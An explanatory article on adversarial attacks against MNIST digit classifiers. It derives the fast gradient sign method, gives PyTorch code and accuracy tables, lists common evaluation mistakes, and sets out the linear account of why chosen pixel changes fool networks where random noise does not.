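# Adversarial attacks on a digit classifier: how small pixel changes fool a standard neural network, and why

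## What does a clean digit classifier compute, and what counts as an attack on it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it even though its true label is the same. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They altered photographs and handwritten digits by amounts a person could hardly notice, and networks that had classified the originals correctly misclassified the altered copies. Research on such attacks now covers spam filters, malware detectors and speech recognition as well as images, but many of its basic experiments use a much smaller problem, recognizing the ten handwritten digits. A neural network trained in the usual way classifies about 99% of unseen digits correctly, but small pixel changes chosen to fool it can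 make it misclassify almost all of them.

### The MNIST digits

The digits come from MNIST, a public data set of 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe in *The MNIST Database* how they assembled it from two collections of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), one written by Census Bureau employees and the other by high-school students, whose digits were harder to recognise. They took half of the training set and half of the test set from each collection. They also kept the writers of the test digits out of the training set, so test accuracy measures performance on unfamiliar handwriting.

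Each MNIST image is a grid of 28 × 28 = 784 grey pixels. The original scans were black and white, and grey levels appeared when the makers shrank each digit to fit a 20 × 20 box, which softened the edges of the strokes. The files store each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255 (full ink), and researchers studying attacks usually divide by 255 so that values run from 0 to 1. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) reports that in an average image over 80% of pixels are exactly 0 or 1 and only 6% fall between 0.2 and 0.8. It also warns that results on MNIST do not always carry over to harder tasks. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) agrees that MNIST is typically a poor choice for studying adversarial examples, but adds that if defences against small pixel changes are going to work on any vision task, that task is probably MNIST.

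### From pixels to a loss

Inkawhich (2018), in *Adversarial Example Generation*, a tutorial for the PyTorch software library, attacks a small convolutional network of a kind many people build as a first exercise. The first layer slides 32 filters, each 3 × 3 pixels, across the image of a digit and produces 32 maps of 26 × 26 values. The second layer applies 64 filters to those maps and produces 64 maps of 24 × 24. After each of these layers, a rectifier (ReLU) replaces negative values with zero. Max pooling then keeps the largest value in each 2 × 2 block, which leaves 64 maps of 12 × 12, or 9,216 numbers. A fully connected layer reduces these to 128 numbers, and a last layer reduces those to ten. The network has about 1.2 million adjustable weights.

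The ten final numbers are the logits, one score for each digit, and the network predicts the digit with the largest one. The softmax function turns the logits z₀ to z₉ into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₀) + … + exp(z₉))

Suppose an image of a 7 produces a logit of 9 for "7", 4 for "2", 3 for "9" and 0 for the other seven digits. Softmax then gives "7" a probability of 99.0% and "2" a probability of 0.7%. The cross-entropy loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the true digit, or about 0.01 here. If the logit for "7" fell to 5 and the logit for "2" rose to 6, the probability of "7" would drop to 26%, the loss would rise to 1.36, and the network would predict a 2.

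Training lowers this loss by changing the weights. CERN's *Classifier for the MNIST dataset using PyTorch*, a notebook with the same architecture, contains the usual loop, which runs a batch of images forward, computes the loss, runs a backward pass, and updates the weights. The backward pass starts from the derivative of the loss with respect to each logit, which is pᵢ − 1 for the true digit and pᵢ for every other digit. It then applies the chain rule backward through the layers to get the derivative of the loss with respect to every weight.

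Continuing the same calculation one step further, to the pixels, with the weights held fixed, gives 784 numbers, one per pixel. Each is the rate at which the loss rises as that pixel gets more ink. Together they form the input gradient, written g. For a small change δ to the image, the loss rises by approximately g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g₇₈₄δ₇₈₄. Ordinary training doesn't use g, but most white-box attacks depend on it, including the simplest, the fast gradient sign method.

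### Why high accuracy leaves room for attacks

Inkawhich's network classifies 9,873 of the 10,000 test images correctly, a clean accuracy of 98.73%. Each image is a point in a 784-dimensional space, and clean accuracy doesn't measure how the network classifies other points nearby.

Training also ignores images outside the data. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write its goal as finding the weights θ that minimise the average loss L(θ, x, y) over images x and labels y from the data. An image that differs from a training image by one grey level has no effect on this average unless it is also in the data. If each pixel may change by up to 0.3, it has at least 77 permitted values on the 0-to-255 scale, so every training image has at least 77⁷⁸⁴ neighbours, a number about 1,480 digits long.

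People had assumed that within some small radius of a training image, a network should still give the correct class a high probability. Szegedy and colleagues stated this assumption explicitly, and their attacks showed that it fails. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that a large enough network can in principle represent a function that resists attack, but that standard training does not specify such a function.

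Testing a few thousand random neighbours of an image would not show that the classifier gets all of its neighbours right. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A million random trials would have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure. An attacker searches for failures directly, so researchers with no interest in security also use attacks to estimate the worst case.

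### A formal definition

Write f(x) for the class that the network predicts for image x, and y for the true label. The perturbation δ is a list of 784 changes, one per pixel, and ‖δ‖ is some measure of its size. The image x + δ is an adversarial example within a budget ε if it meets these conditions:

- f(x) = y, so the network classifies the original correctly;
- f(x + δ) ≠ y;
- the true label of x + δ is still y;
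- ‖δ‖ ≤ ε;
- every pixel of x + δ lies between 0 and 1, so that the result is a valid image.

Papers differ on the first condition, and Carlini and colleagues note that some require only that the prediction change. The condition on the true label is harder to apply because only people can check it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, express it with a "labeling oracle", a function that returns the label a human would give. No one can run such a function inside an attack program, so most researchers drop the condition and choose an ε they hope is small enough for it to hold anyway.

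### Measuring the size of a change

Nearly all work on images measures the size of the change δ in one of three ways, which *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) defines for pixel values between 0 and 1. The L0 norm counts the pixels that change, though strictly it is not a norm, since doubling δ leaves it the same. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, however many others change.

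Suppose an attacker alters three pixels of a 7, by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.2. The change has an L0 norm of 3, an L2 norm of √(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.04) = √0.49 = 0.7, and an L∞ norm of 0.6. The table compares this change with others to the same digit.

| Change | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three pixels change by +0.6, +0.3 and −0.2 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Every pixel changes by 0.1 | 784 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| Every pixel changes by 0.3 | 784 | 8.4 | 0.3 |
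| A solid stroke, 20 pixels tall and 2 wide, moves one pixel sideways | 40 | 6.3 | 1.0 |

The norms rank these changes differently, so a budget is meaningful only when its norm is specified. An L∞ budget of 0.1 allows a faint change to every pixel but rules out the three-pixel edit, while an L0 budget of 3 allows the three-pixel edit but rules out the faint change.

The strength of an attack at a given ε also depends on the pixel scale. Inkawhich's network, like many others, receives standardised pixels. The code subtracts 0.1307 from each value and divides by 0.3081, so a budget of 0.3 on the original 0-to-1 scale is about 0.97 in the units that enter the first layer. The tutorial converts each image back to the original scale before adding the perturbation. Skipping that step makes the attack much weaker than the stated ε suggests.

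### Two ways to pose the attack

One can ask for the smallest change that works:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem this way, using the L2 norm and a chosen wrong class in place of "any class but y". The answer for one image is its distance from the nearest image that the network classifies differently. Finding that distance exactly is hard, so they approximated it.

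The alternative is to fix the budget and do as much damage as possible inside it:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and 0 ≤ x + δ ≤ 1

Mądry and colleagues use this form. It resembles training, except that the weights are fixed and the image changes. It suits gradient methods because the loss changes smoothly with the image, while the predicted class changes abruptly. The loss is a close but imperfect proxy for misclassification. A loss below ln 2 ≈ 0.69 means that the true digit has more than half the probability, so the prediction must be right. A loss above ln 10 ≈ 2.30 means that the true digit has less than a tenth, so one of the other nine digits must have more and the prediction must be wrong. Between these values, the prediction can be right or wrong.

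Both forms lead to the same summary figure, robust accuracy at budget ε, which is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly for every permitted δ. At a budget of zero, this equals clean accuracy. Suppose the network classifies three digits correctly, and the smallest L∞ changes that fool it are 0.08 for the first, 0.15 for the second and 0.35 for the third. Robust accuracy on the three is then 2/3 at a budget of 0.1 and 1/3 at 0.3.

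Researchers can rarely compute robust accuracy exactly, because they would need to find the true worst case for each image. An attack that fails on a digit may have missed an adversarial example. The accuracy left after an attack is therefore only an upper bound on robust accuracy, as Carlini and Wagner stress. A guaranteed lower bound requires a mathematical proof about the network.

### Threat models

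Robust accuracy also depends on the attacker's goal, knowledge and permitted changes, which security researchers set out in a threat model.

An untargeted attack on an image of a 7 succeeds if the classifier labels it as any other digit. A targeted attack must produce one chosen label, such as 2. This is harder, and the difficulty depends on the label chosen, so Carlini and Wagner report results for a random target, the easiest target and the hardest target.

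A white-box attacker knows the architecture and all the weights, and so can compute the input gradient. A black-box attacker lacks the weights, but authors disagree about what else is missing. Inkawhich's black-box attacker can submit inputs and observe outputs but knows nothing about the architecture. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* assumes the attacker knows both the architecture and the training procedure, and treats query access as a separate matter. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming full knowledge when testing a defence, in line with the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if everything except the key is public. A network that withstands every white-box attack also withstands black-box ones, but the converse is not true.

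A norm and a budget usually define the permitted changes, along with the often unstated assumption that the attacker can edit pixel values directly. Someone who could only write on the paper before it was scanned would have far less control. Attacks also differ in when they occur. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning separates evasion, which alters inputs to a finished model, from poisoning, which tampers with the training data or the model during training. Adversarial examples as defined above are evasion attacks. The usual MNIST experiment is a white-box, untargeted attack at test time with an L∞ budget of up to 0.3.

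### How well a norm stands in for the eye

Adversarial changes are often called imperceptible, and a norm measures this only roughly. Moving a stroke by one pixel, as in the table, barely alters how a digit looks but reaches the maximum possible L∞ norm. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) makes the same point about slight rotations and shifts, and adds that a change with a small norm can alter what people perceive, for instance by removing an important edge. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found in a behavioural study that no pixel p-norm fits human perception, and neither do several more elaborate measures of similarity. Of the 32 papers on attacks that it surveyed, 27 used such norms, half of those because earlier papers had.

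For large colour photographs the mismatch often does little harm, because the budgets are tiny. Goodfellow and colleagues fooled a photograph classifier with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. A change that small is invisible whatever its pattern. With larger changes, the pattern matters for photographs too. Tramèr and colleagues show two changes to a photograph of a goldfinch that have the same L2 norm. One replaces the bird with a pineapple, while the other adds random noise and leaves the bird in place.

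Attacks on digits need much larger budgets. An L∞ budget of 0.3 lets each pixel change by up to 76 of the 255 grey steps, which is easy to see on a flat background. Inkawhich finds that the perturbations start to show at 0.15 and are quite evident at 0.3, although people can still name the digit. The digit stays readable because its pixels are nearly binary. Background at 0 can rise to at most 0.3 and full ink at 1 can fall no lower than 0.7, so the stroke remains darker than its surroundings. Goodfellow and colleagues argue on these grounds that a classifier ought to cope with such changes. The argument no longer holds at a budget of 0.5, because an attacker can then turn every digit into the same uniform grey. The sensible requirement for MNIST is therefore that the digit stay readable, which is weaker than requiring the change to be invisible.

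Even that requirement does not hold for every perturbation within 0.3. Tramèr and colleagues tried to change the digit that people read while staying inside the budget. For each of 100 test images, their program searched for the training image of a different class that was closest after small rotations and shifts, and used it to build the change. A change succeeded if more than 70% of the human labellers agreed on a new digit. At a budget of 0.3, the program's changes succeeded on 21% of the images and changes made by hand succeeded on 26%. At 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%. A network that keeps its old answer on such an image counts as robust by the formula, even though most labellers would say the answer is wrong.

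These cases weaken the claim that a network with high robust accuracy at 0.3 classifies digits as people do. They are a much weaker excuse for a network that fails under noise so faint that a 7 still looks like a 7. Carlini and colleagues defend norm budgets for this kind of test because a model that fails it will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, although passing it does not establish safety against them.

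## What happens when the simplest attack is run on a digit classifier?

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes every pixel of an image by the same amount, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues introduced it in 2014 as a faster alternative to the search that Szegedy and colleagues had used. It needs one forward pass and one backward pass per image. Inkawhich's script processes the 10,000 test digits seven times, one image at a time, in about two and a half minutes. Changing each pixel by 0.3 lowers his network's accuracy from 98.73% to 16.54%.

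### Deriving the step

Finding the change δ that raises the loss most within an L∞ budget is hard, because the loss of a neural network bends in complicated ways as the image changes. FGSM instead maximises the linear approximation to that rise, g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g₇₈₄δ₇₈₄, where g is the input gradient. The budget limits each pixel separately, to −ε ≤ δᵢ ≤ ε, and a large change to one pixel leaves the allowance of the others untouched. The attacker can therefore maximise each product gᵢδᵢ on its own. If gᵢ is positive, the best choice is δᵢ = +ε. If gᵢ is negative, it is δᵢ = −ε. Either way the product equals ε|gᵢ|. If gᵢ is zero, the pixel has no effect on the approximation and stays as it is. In one formula:

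δ = ε · sign(g)

This raises the approximate loss by ε(|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g₇₈₄|), and no other change within the budget can raise it more. Because all 784 pixels contribute, the total can be large even when ε is small.

Under the L∞ norm, the size of each derivative doesn't affect the step, so a pixel with a derivative of 0.001 changes as much as a pixel with a derivative of 1. The L2 norm limits the combined change across all pixels, so the best step is proportional to the gradient, δ = ε · g/‖g‖₂, which concentrates the change on the pixels with the largest derivatives.

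Every pixel in the attacked image must also stay between 0 and 1. This limit, too, applies to each pixel separately, so the attacker can take the full step and then clip the result, replacing values below 0 with 0 and values above 1 with 1. The clipped step is still the best one for the linear approximation.

FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a classifier that chooses between two classes using a weighted sum of the pixels, because the loss depends only on that sum and always rises as the sum moves towards the wrong class. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of the unmodified digits and 99% of the attacked ones at ε = 0.25. The gradient is always a multiple of the weights, so before clipping the attack adds one fixed pattern to every 3 and the reverse of that pattern to every 7. The researchers remark that a human observer would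 not recognise any connection between this pattern and the difference between the two digits.

### Four pixels by hand

Take an image with only four pixels and a classifier that separates 7s from 1s with the score

s = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ − x₄

A positive score means "7", and the probability of "7" is 1/(1 + exp(−s)). Suppose the image is a 7 with pixels 0.8, 0.3, 0 and 0.9. Its score is 2.4 − 0.6 + 0 − 0.9 = 0.9, so the classifier gives "7" a probability of 71%, and the loss is 0.34. The derivative of the loss with respect to each pixel is −(1 − 0.71) times the weight of that pixel, or about −0.29 times the weight. With a budget of 0.2, FGSM does the following:

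| Pixel | Value | Derivative | After the step | After clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.8 | −0.87 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| x₂ | 0.3 | +0.58 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x₃ | 0 | −0.29 | −0.2 | 0 |
| x₄ | 0.9 | +0.29 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The new score is 1.8 − 1.0 + 0 − 1.0 = −0.2. The probability of "7" falls to 45%, the loss rises to 0.80, and the classifier now outputs "1".

Clipping leaves x₃ unchanged because less ink there would raise the loss, but the pixel is already blank. Clipping also halves the movement of x₄. Without clipping, the score would have fallen by 0.2 × (3 + 2 + 1 + 1) = 1.4 instead of 1.1. The linear approximation predicts that the loss rises by 0.32, but it actually rises by 0.46 because the loss gets steeper as the probability of the right answer falls.

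Clipping has a large effect on real digits because they are mostly blank background. *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports that FGSM changes on MNIST at ε = 0.1255, or 32 of the 255 grey steps, add up to an average of 55.8 per image after clipping. If all 784 pixels changed by the full amount, the total would be 98.4, so the actual change is about 43% smaller than the budget allows.

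### The attack in code

For a network that takes pixels on the 0-to-1 scale, the attack fits in five lines of PyTorch:

```python
x.requires_grad_(True)
loss = F.cross_entropy(model(x), y)
g = torch.autograd.grad(loss, x)[0]
x_adv = (x + eps * g.sign()).clamp(0, 1).detach()
prediction = model(x_adv).argmax(dim=1)
```

The first line turns on derivatives for the pixels, which training code normally leaves off. The second runs the forward pass and computes the loss against the true digit y. The third runs the backward pass to the image and returns one derivative per pixel. No optimiser step follows, so the weights stay the same. The fourth line replaces each derivative with its sign (+1, −1 or 0), multiplies by ε, adds this to the image and clips the result. The last line classifies the attacked image.

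Inkawhich's version has a few more steps because his network takes standardised pixels. He computes the gradient on the standardised image, converts the image back to the 0-to-1 scale, takes the step, clips, standardises again and reclassifies. Mixing the two scales is safe because the derivative with respect to a standardised pixel is 0.3081 times the derivative with respect to the original pixel, and multiplying a derivative by a positive number doesn't change its sign. For the same reason, it doesn't matter whether the code averages or sums the loss over a batch of images.

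### Results on the tutorial's network

Inkawhich's tutorial has had two versions, each with a different network. The older network has two convolutional layers, with 10 and 20 filters, and a hidden layer of 50 units. It has about 22,000 weights, compared with 1.2 million in the current network. *Fast Gradient Sign Attack*, an online notebook, contains a run of the older version. The table gives the accuracy of both networks.

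| ε | Current network | Older network |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.73% | 98.1% |
| 0.05 | 96.30% | 94.3% |
| 0.10 | 90.59% | 85.1% |
| 0.15 | 77.93% | 68.3% |
| 0.20 | 55.79% | 43.0% |
| 0.25 | 32.54% | 20.8% |
| 0.30 | 16.54% | 8.7% |

A single gradient step lowers the current network's accuracy by only 8 percentage points as the budget grows from 0 to 0.1. Accuracy falls another 35 points by 0.2 and 39 more by 0.3, but at those budgets the noise is plainly visible.

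The attack is untargeted, meaning it doesn't aim for a particular wrong digit. Some of the successful examples Inkawhich shows are mistakes a person might make with bad handwriting, such as labeling a 4 as a 9 or a 3 as a 5. Others are stranger, such as labeling a 2 as a 0 or a 1 as an 8.

Inkawhich writes that accuracy falls to the level of random guessing, 10% for ten classes, between ε = 0.25 and ε = 0.3, but in his own log it is still 16.54% at 0.3. He seems to have written the sentence for the older network, whose accuracy does cross 10% in that interval. His remarks about a drop of about 4 points at ε = 0.05 and a drop of 25 points between 0.15 and 0.2 also fit the older figures better.

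A classifier that guesses at random is right 10% of the time, but accuracy under attack can fall well below that because the attack pushes each image away from its correct label.

### Why other networks give other figures

Goodfellow and colleagues ran FGSM at ε = 0.25 on two kinds of MNIST classifier. Softmax regression, which computes the ten logits from the pixels with no hidden layer, misclassified 99.9% of the attacked digits. A maxout network, in which each hidden unit outputs the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4%. Average confidence in the wrong answers was 79.3% for softmax regression and 97.6% for the maxout network. Inkawhich's current network misclassifies 67.5% at the same ε. Mądry and colleagues report that a convolutional network's accuracy fell from 99.2% on clean digits to 6.4% under FGSM at ε = 0.3.

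Error rates under FGSM differ partly because a linear approximation suits some models better than others. The logits of softmax regression are exactly linear in the pixels, so the gradient at the original image remains a good guide across the whole step. In a network with hidden layers, units switch on and off as the image changes, so the gradient can become a poor guide before the step ends. A lower error rate may therefore mean that the network is harder to fool, or only that a single straight step is a poor way to attack it.

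Network size also affects the result. Mądry and colleagues began with a tiny network of 2 and 4 filters and kept doubling its size. Without any defence, the larger networks withstood one-step attacks better, especially at small budgets. The two tutorial networks follow this pattern, but size alone does not determine the ranking. The network that fell to 6.4% has a hidden layer of 1,024 units, eight times as wide as Inkawhich's. *Exploring the Effect of DNN Depth on Adversarial Attacks* (2025) compared MNIST networks of different depths under FGSM and found that the budget influenced the results more than depth did.

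Error under attack can vary even for a single architecture, depending on how long it has been trained. *From adversarial examples to training robust models*, a tutorial chapter, trains a standard convolutional network for ten passes over the training data and attacks it after each pass with a multi-step variant of FGSM at ε = 0.1. Between the third and the ninth pass, error on clean digits fell from 2.0% to 1.1%, while error under attack rose from 60% to 71%.

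A smaller difference between implementations is the label they use to compute the loss. Inkawhich uses the true label. *mnist_tutorial.py*, a script from the CleverHans attack library, passes no labels to the attack, so the attack uses the network's own prediction. The two labels differ only when the network already misclassifies the digit, which happens for about one image in a hundred at a clean accuracy near 99%. In those cases, the CleverHans script pushes the image away from the wrong answer and may accidentally restore the right one.

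A single FGSM result therefore applies to one trained network and one implementation of the attack. A ten-point difference between two published MNIST results is weak evidence that one design is safer than the other, unless both networks were attacked with the same code.

### Common mistakes

The most damaging errors involve units. If someone applied a budget of 0.3 to standardised pixels, the change would be only about 0.09 on the original scale, and Inkawhich's network would appear to keep more than 90% accuracy at 0.3 when the true figure is 16.54%. Units also affect comparisons between papers. Goodfellow and colleagues report an error rate of 87.15% at ε = 0.1 on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, but they had rescaled the pixels to a standard deviation of roughly 0.5, so 0.1 is not a tenth of the pixel range.

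Clipping on the wrong scale causes the opposite error. After standardisation, a blank pixel has the value −0.42 and full ink has the value 2.82. Clipping those values to the range 0 to 1 turns full ink into a mid-grey of 0.44 on the original scale and lightens the blank background to 0.13. The digit loses most of its contrast even without an attack, so a run at ε = 0 exposes the mistake by failing to reproduce the clean accuracy exactly. Another check is to measure the largest pixel change in the finished images, which should equal ε, as it does in the measurements in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*.

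Without clipping, the attack is too strong, because blank pixels drop to −0.3 and inked ones rise to 1.3, values that no image file can hold. The short FGSM function in *From adversarial examples to training robust models* omits this step, and the code that evaluates the network adds the perturbation to the digit without checking the range. This lets the attacker change digits far more than the stated rules allow, since clipping would cancel more than two fifths of the movement. The omission would matter little on photographs with few pure black or white pixels.

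Leaving dropout on during the attack causes a less obvious problem. During training, Inkawhich's network randomly switches off about a quarter of the 9,216 pooled values and half of the 128 hidden ones on every pass, to discourage overfitting. His script turns dropout off before the attack by calling `model.eval()`. Without that call, the gradient comes from one randomly thinned network and the final prediction from another. Some attacks then count as successes only because dropout changed the prediction, and others fail because their gradient was computed on a different thinned network. The results also vary from run to run.

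Researchers also have to decide how to count digits that the network misclassified before any attack. Inkawhich doesn't attack them but counts them as errors at every budget, so his figures are accuracies over all 10,000 digits, not success rates for the attack. At ε = 0.05 the network makes 370 errors, of which 127 were there already and FGSM caused 243. Crediting the attack with all 370 would overstate its success by about half. At ε = 0.3 the choice hardly matters, because the attack fools 8,219 of the 9,873 digits it could fool, or 83.2%, and the overall error rate is 83.5%. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers always to report clean accuracy, which lets readers convert one figure into the other.

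The attack has no effect if the input gradient is zero at every pixel, as a beginner describes in *Zero gradients when trying to implement FGSM*, a question on the PyTorch forum. The sign of zero is zero, so the image stays the same however large ε is. One possible cause is an overconfident network. If the logit for the true digit exceeds all the others by about 100, the derivatives of the loss are too small for 32-bit arithmetic and round to zero. Accuracy under attack would then equal clean accuracy, and a reader could mistake the network for a perfectly robust one.

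### Why surviving FGSM does not make a network robust

The 16.54% accuracy of Inkawhich's network at ε = 0.3 is only an upper bound on its robust accuracy, because FGSM tests just one of the images within the budget, and another might fool the network where that one fails. First, the attack can overshoot. A network may misclassify a digit after a step of 0.1 along the gradient sign but classify it correctly again after a step of 0.3, and an attack at ε = 0.3 tests only the larger step. Second, derivatives change along the way. A pixel whose derivative is slightly positive at the start may have a negative one once the other pixels have moved, and its full step of ε then lowers the loss. In their lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain that FGSM works only as far as the gradient at the original image predicts the network's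 behaviour around it, so they strongly discourage using it to attack or defend networks.

A network's accuracy can be much lower under a stronger attack than under FGSM. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, an undefended network kept 32.7% accuracy under FGSM but only 3.5% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats small FGSM steps and returns to the permitted region after each. The same network trained on FGSM examples scored 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD, so the training protected it against FGSM perturbations but not against others in the permitted region.

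Simple arithmetic can show that an FGSM result on MNIST is misleading. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy for a defence at ε = 0.7, tested only with FGSM. At that budget an attacker can make all digits the same grey, and no classifier can name 70% of identical images correctly, so FGSM had missed changes that were available to the attacker.

Carlini and colleagues recommend some basic checks for such failures. Attack success should rise with the budget, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing when the distortion is very large, and many-step attacks should outperform one-step attacks. Sabre, a published defence, failed the last check. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) reports that Sabre's original evaluation found higher accuracy under 100 steps of PGD than under one step of FGSM. This result pointed to a fault in the test,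 and correcting one line of code was enough to break the defence.

Researchers still run FGSM on MNIST, but usually alongside stronger attacks. *Evasion Attacks* (2026) tests a small convolutional network with both FGSM and 20-step PGD at budgets from 0 to 0.3. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) plots accuracy under both attacks at budgets from 0 to 0.4 in steps of 0.01. It also uses the Carlini and Wagner attack, which has no fixed budget and looks for the smallest change that fools the network.

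## Why do small chosen changes work when random noise does not?

Szegedy and colleagues, who discovered adversarial examples in 2013, tested several small MNIST classifiers. Two of them had two hidden layers of sigmoid units, 100 per layer in one and 200 in the other, and misclassified about 1.6% of the test digits. For each digit, the researchers searched for a very small change that would produce a wrong answer. They measured its size as the root-mean-square change per pixel, on a scale where full ink is 1. Changes averaging 0.058 for the smaller network and 0.065 for the larger one reduced accuracy to 0%. The researchers also added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, more than fifteen times as much per pixel. The noisy digits were hardly readable, but 51% of the classifications were still correct.

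Weaker noise had very little effect. The table shows errors on training digits, all of which both networks classified correctly before any change. The L2 length of a change is 28 times its size per pixel, because √784 = 28.

| Change | Size per pixel | L2 length | Error, 100-unit network | Error, 200-unit network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen for the network | 0.058 and 0.065 | 1.6 and 1.8 | 100% | 100% |
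| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 2.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.3 | 8.4 | 5% | 4.3% |

More accurate networks show the same contrast. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested an ordinary MNIST network that classified 99.2% of clean digits correctly. With added noise of standard deviation 0.3, it still classified 96.9% correctly. Mądry and colleagues' network was equally accurate on clean digits, but FGSM at ε = 0.3 reduced its accuracy to 6.4%. Before clipping, the noise and the FGSM change both have an L2 length of about 8.4.

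Szegedy and colleagues guessed that adversarial examples are extremely rare but lie close to every image, as rational numbers do among the real numbers. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrate this with a classifier that labels irrational numbers by their sign and gives rational numbers the opposite label. A number drawn at random is almost certain to be irrational, so random tests will almost certainly find no mistakes, yet every number has misclassified numbers arbitrarily close to it. Tanay and Griffin object that nobody had explained why training would produce such a strange rule.

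Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a 4 further and further along its gradient sign and tracked the ten logits of a maxout network. The logits changed in nearly straight lines, and once the prediction was wrong, it stayed wrong over a wide range of ε. This is evidence that the errors fill broad regions, so random noise must be missing them for some reason other than the regions being small.

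### The linear explanation

The explanation that Goodfellow and colleagues proposed is that neural networks behave too much like linear functions. Take a linear classifier with the score

s = w·x = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₇₈₄x₇₈₄

A change δ shifts the score by w·δ. The worst change within an L∞ budget is the FGSM step, which picks every sign to lower the score. The score falls by

ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w₇₈₄|) = ε‖w‖₁

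Now suppose a coin toss decides whether each pixel moves by +ε or −ε. The terms wᵢδᵢ are positive about as often as negative, so they mostly cancel, and the average shift is zero. Because the tosses are independent, the variances of the terms add up to ε²(w₁² + w₂² + … + w₇₈₄²). The typical shift is the square root of this sum, ε‖w‖₂.

If all 784 weights have size 0.05 and ε = 0.1, the two shifts are:

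- chosen signs: 0.1 × 784 × 0.05 = 3.92
- random signs: 0.1 × √784 × 0.05 = 0.14

The chosen change shifts the score √784 = 28 times as far as a typical random change. Both move every pixel by exactly 0.1, so they have the same L0, L2 and L∞ norms and differ only in their signs. If a digit's score is 1 above the threshold, an attacker can push it below with ε = 0.026. Random signs at ε = 0.1 would have to produce a shift of seven standard deviations, and the chance of that is less than one in a trillion.

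The advantage depends on the number of pixels and on how evenly the weight is spread over them. The ratio ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ reaches its maximum, the square root of the number of pixels, when all weights have the same size. The four-pixel classifier in the FGSM example had weights 3, −2, 1 and −1, which give ‖w‖₁ = 7 and ‖w‖₂ = 3.9, so chosen signs had only 1.8 times the effect of random ones. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that people have poor intuitions about this effect because small contributions never add up to much in three dimensions.

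The same sums apply approximately to a neural network, with the input gradient g in place of w. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that designers deliberately make networks nearly linear because such networks are easier to train. Rectifiers and maxout units are piecewise linear, and practitioners tune sigmoid networks so that the units mostly operate in the nearly straight middle of the curve.

### The effect of clipping

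Clipping weakens both kinds of change. Suppose that every pixel is blank or fully inked, as most MNIST pixels are, and that positive and negative weights balance within each group. Clipping then cancels half of the attacker's changes, because they would take a pixel below blank or above full ink, and the shift falls from 3.92 to 1.96. Random noise also loses half of its changes. Each pixel now either moves by 0.1 or stays where it is, so the standard deviation of its change is 0.05 instead of 0.1. The typical shift from noise therefore falls from 0.14 to 0.07, and the attacker's shift is still 28 times as large.

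On real digits, clipping removes 43% of the attacker's shift, which would leave about 2.2 in this example. Its effect on noise is harder to predict, because clipped noise can only add ink to the background. If the weights on the blank pixels don't cancel, the added ink moves the score consistently in one direction, and noise can do more damage than the simple calculation suggests.

### Tests of the linear account

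Softmax regression has no hidden layers, yet its error reaches 99.9% under FGSM at ε = 0.25. This suggests that the weakness does not come from the complicated shape of deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues had already found similar evidence. Fooling their softmax classifier with the lightest weight penalty took an average distortion of 0.062 per pixel, about the same as for the two networks with hidden layers.

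Goodfellow and colleagues also tested whether the errors were accidents of individual networks, in which case averaging the predictions of several networks should remove them. They trained twelve maxout networks from different random starting points and averaged their predictions. FGSM at ε = 0.25 against the whole group produced an error rate of 91.1%, compared with 89.4% for a single network.

In "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples," the most direct test of the difference between chosen and random changes was to train on noise. One maxout network was trained on digits with +ε or −ε added at random to each pixel, and another on digits with noise drawn uniformly between −ε and ε. FGSM still produced error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%, with an average confidence above 97%, so noise training barely helped. The linear account predicts this result. Random noise hardly moves the score,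 so it seldom gives the network a harder example to learn from, and in many cases it lowers the loss.

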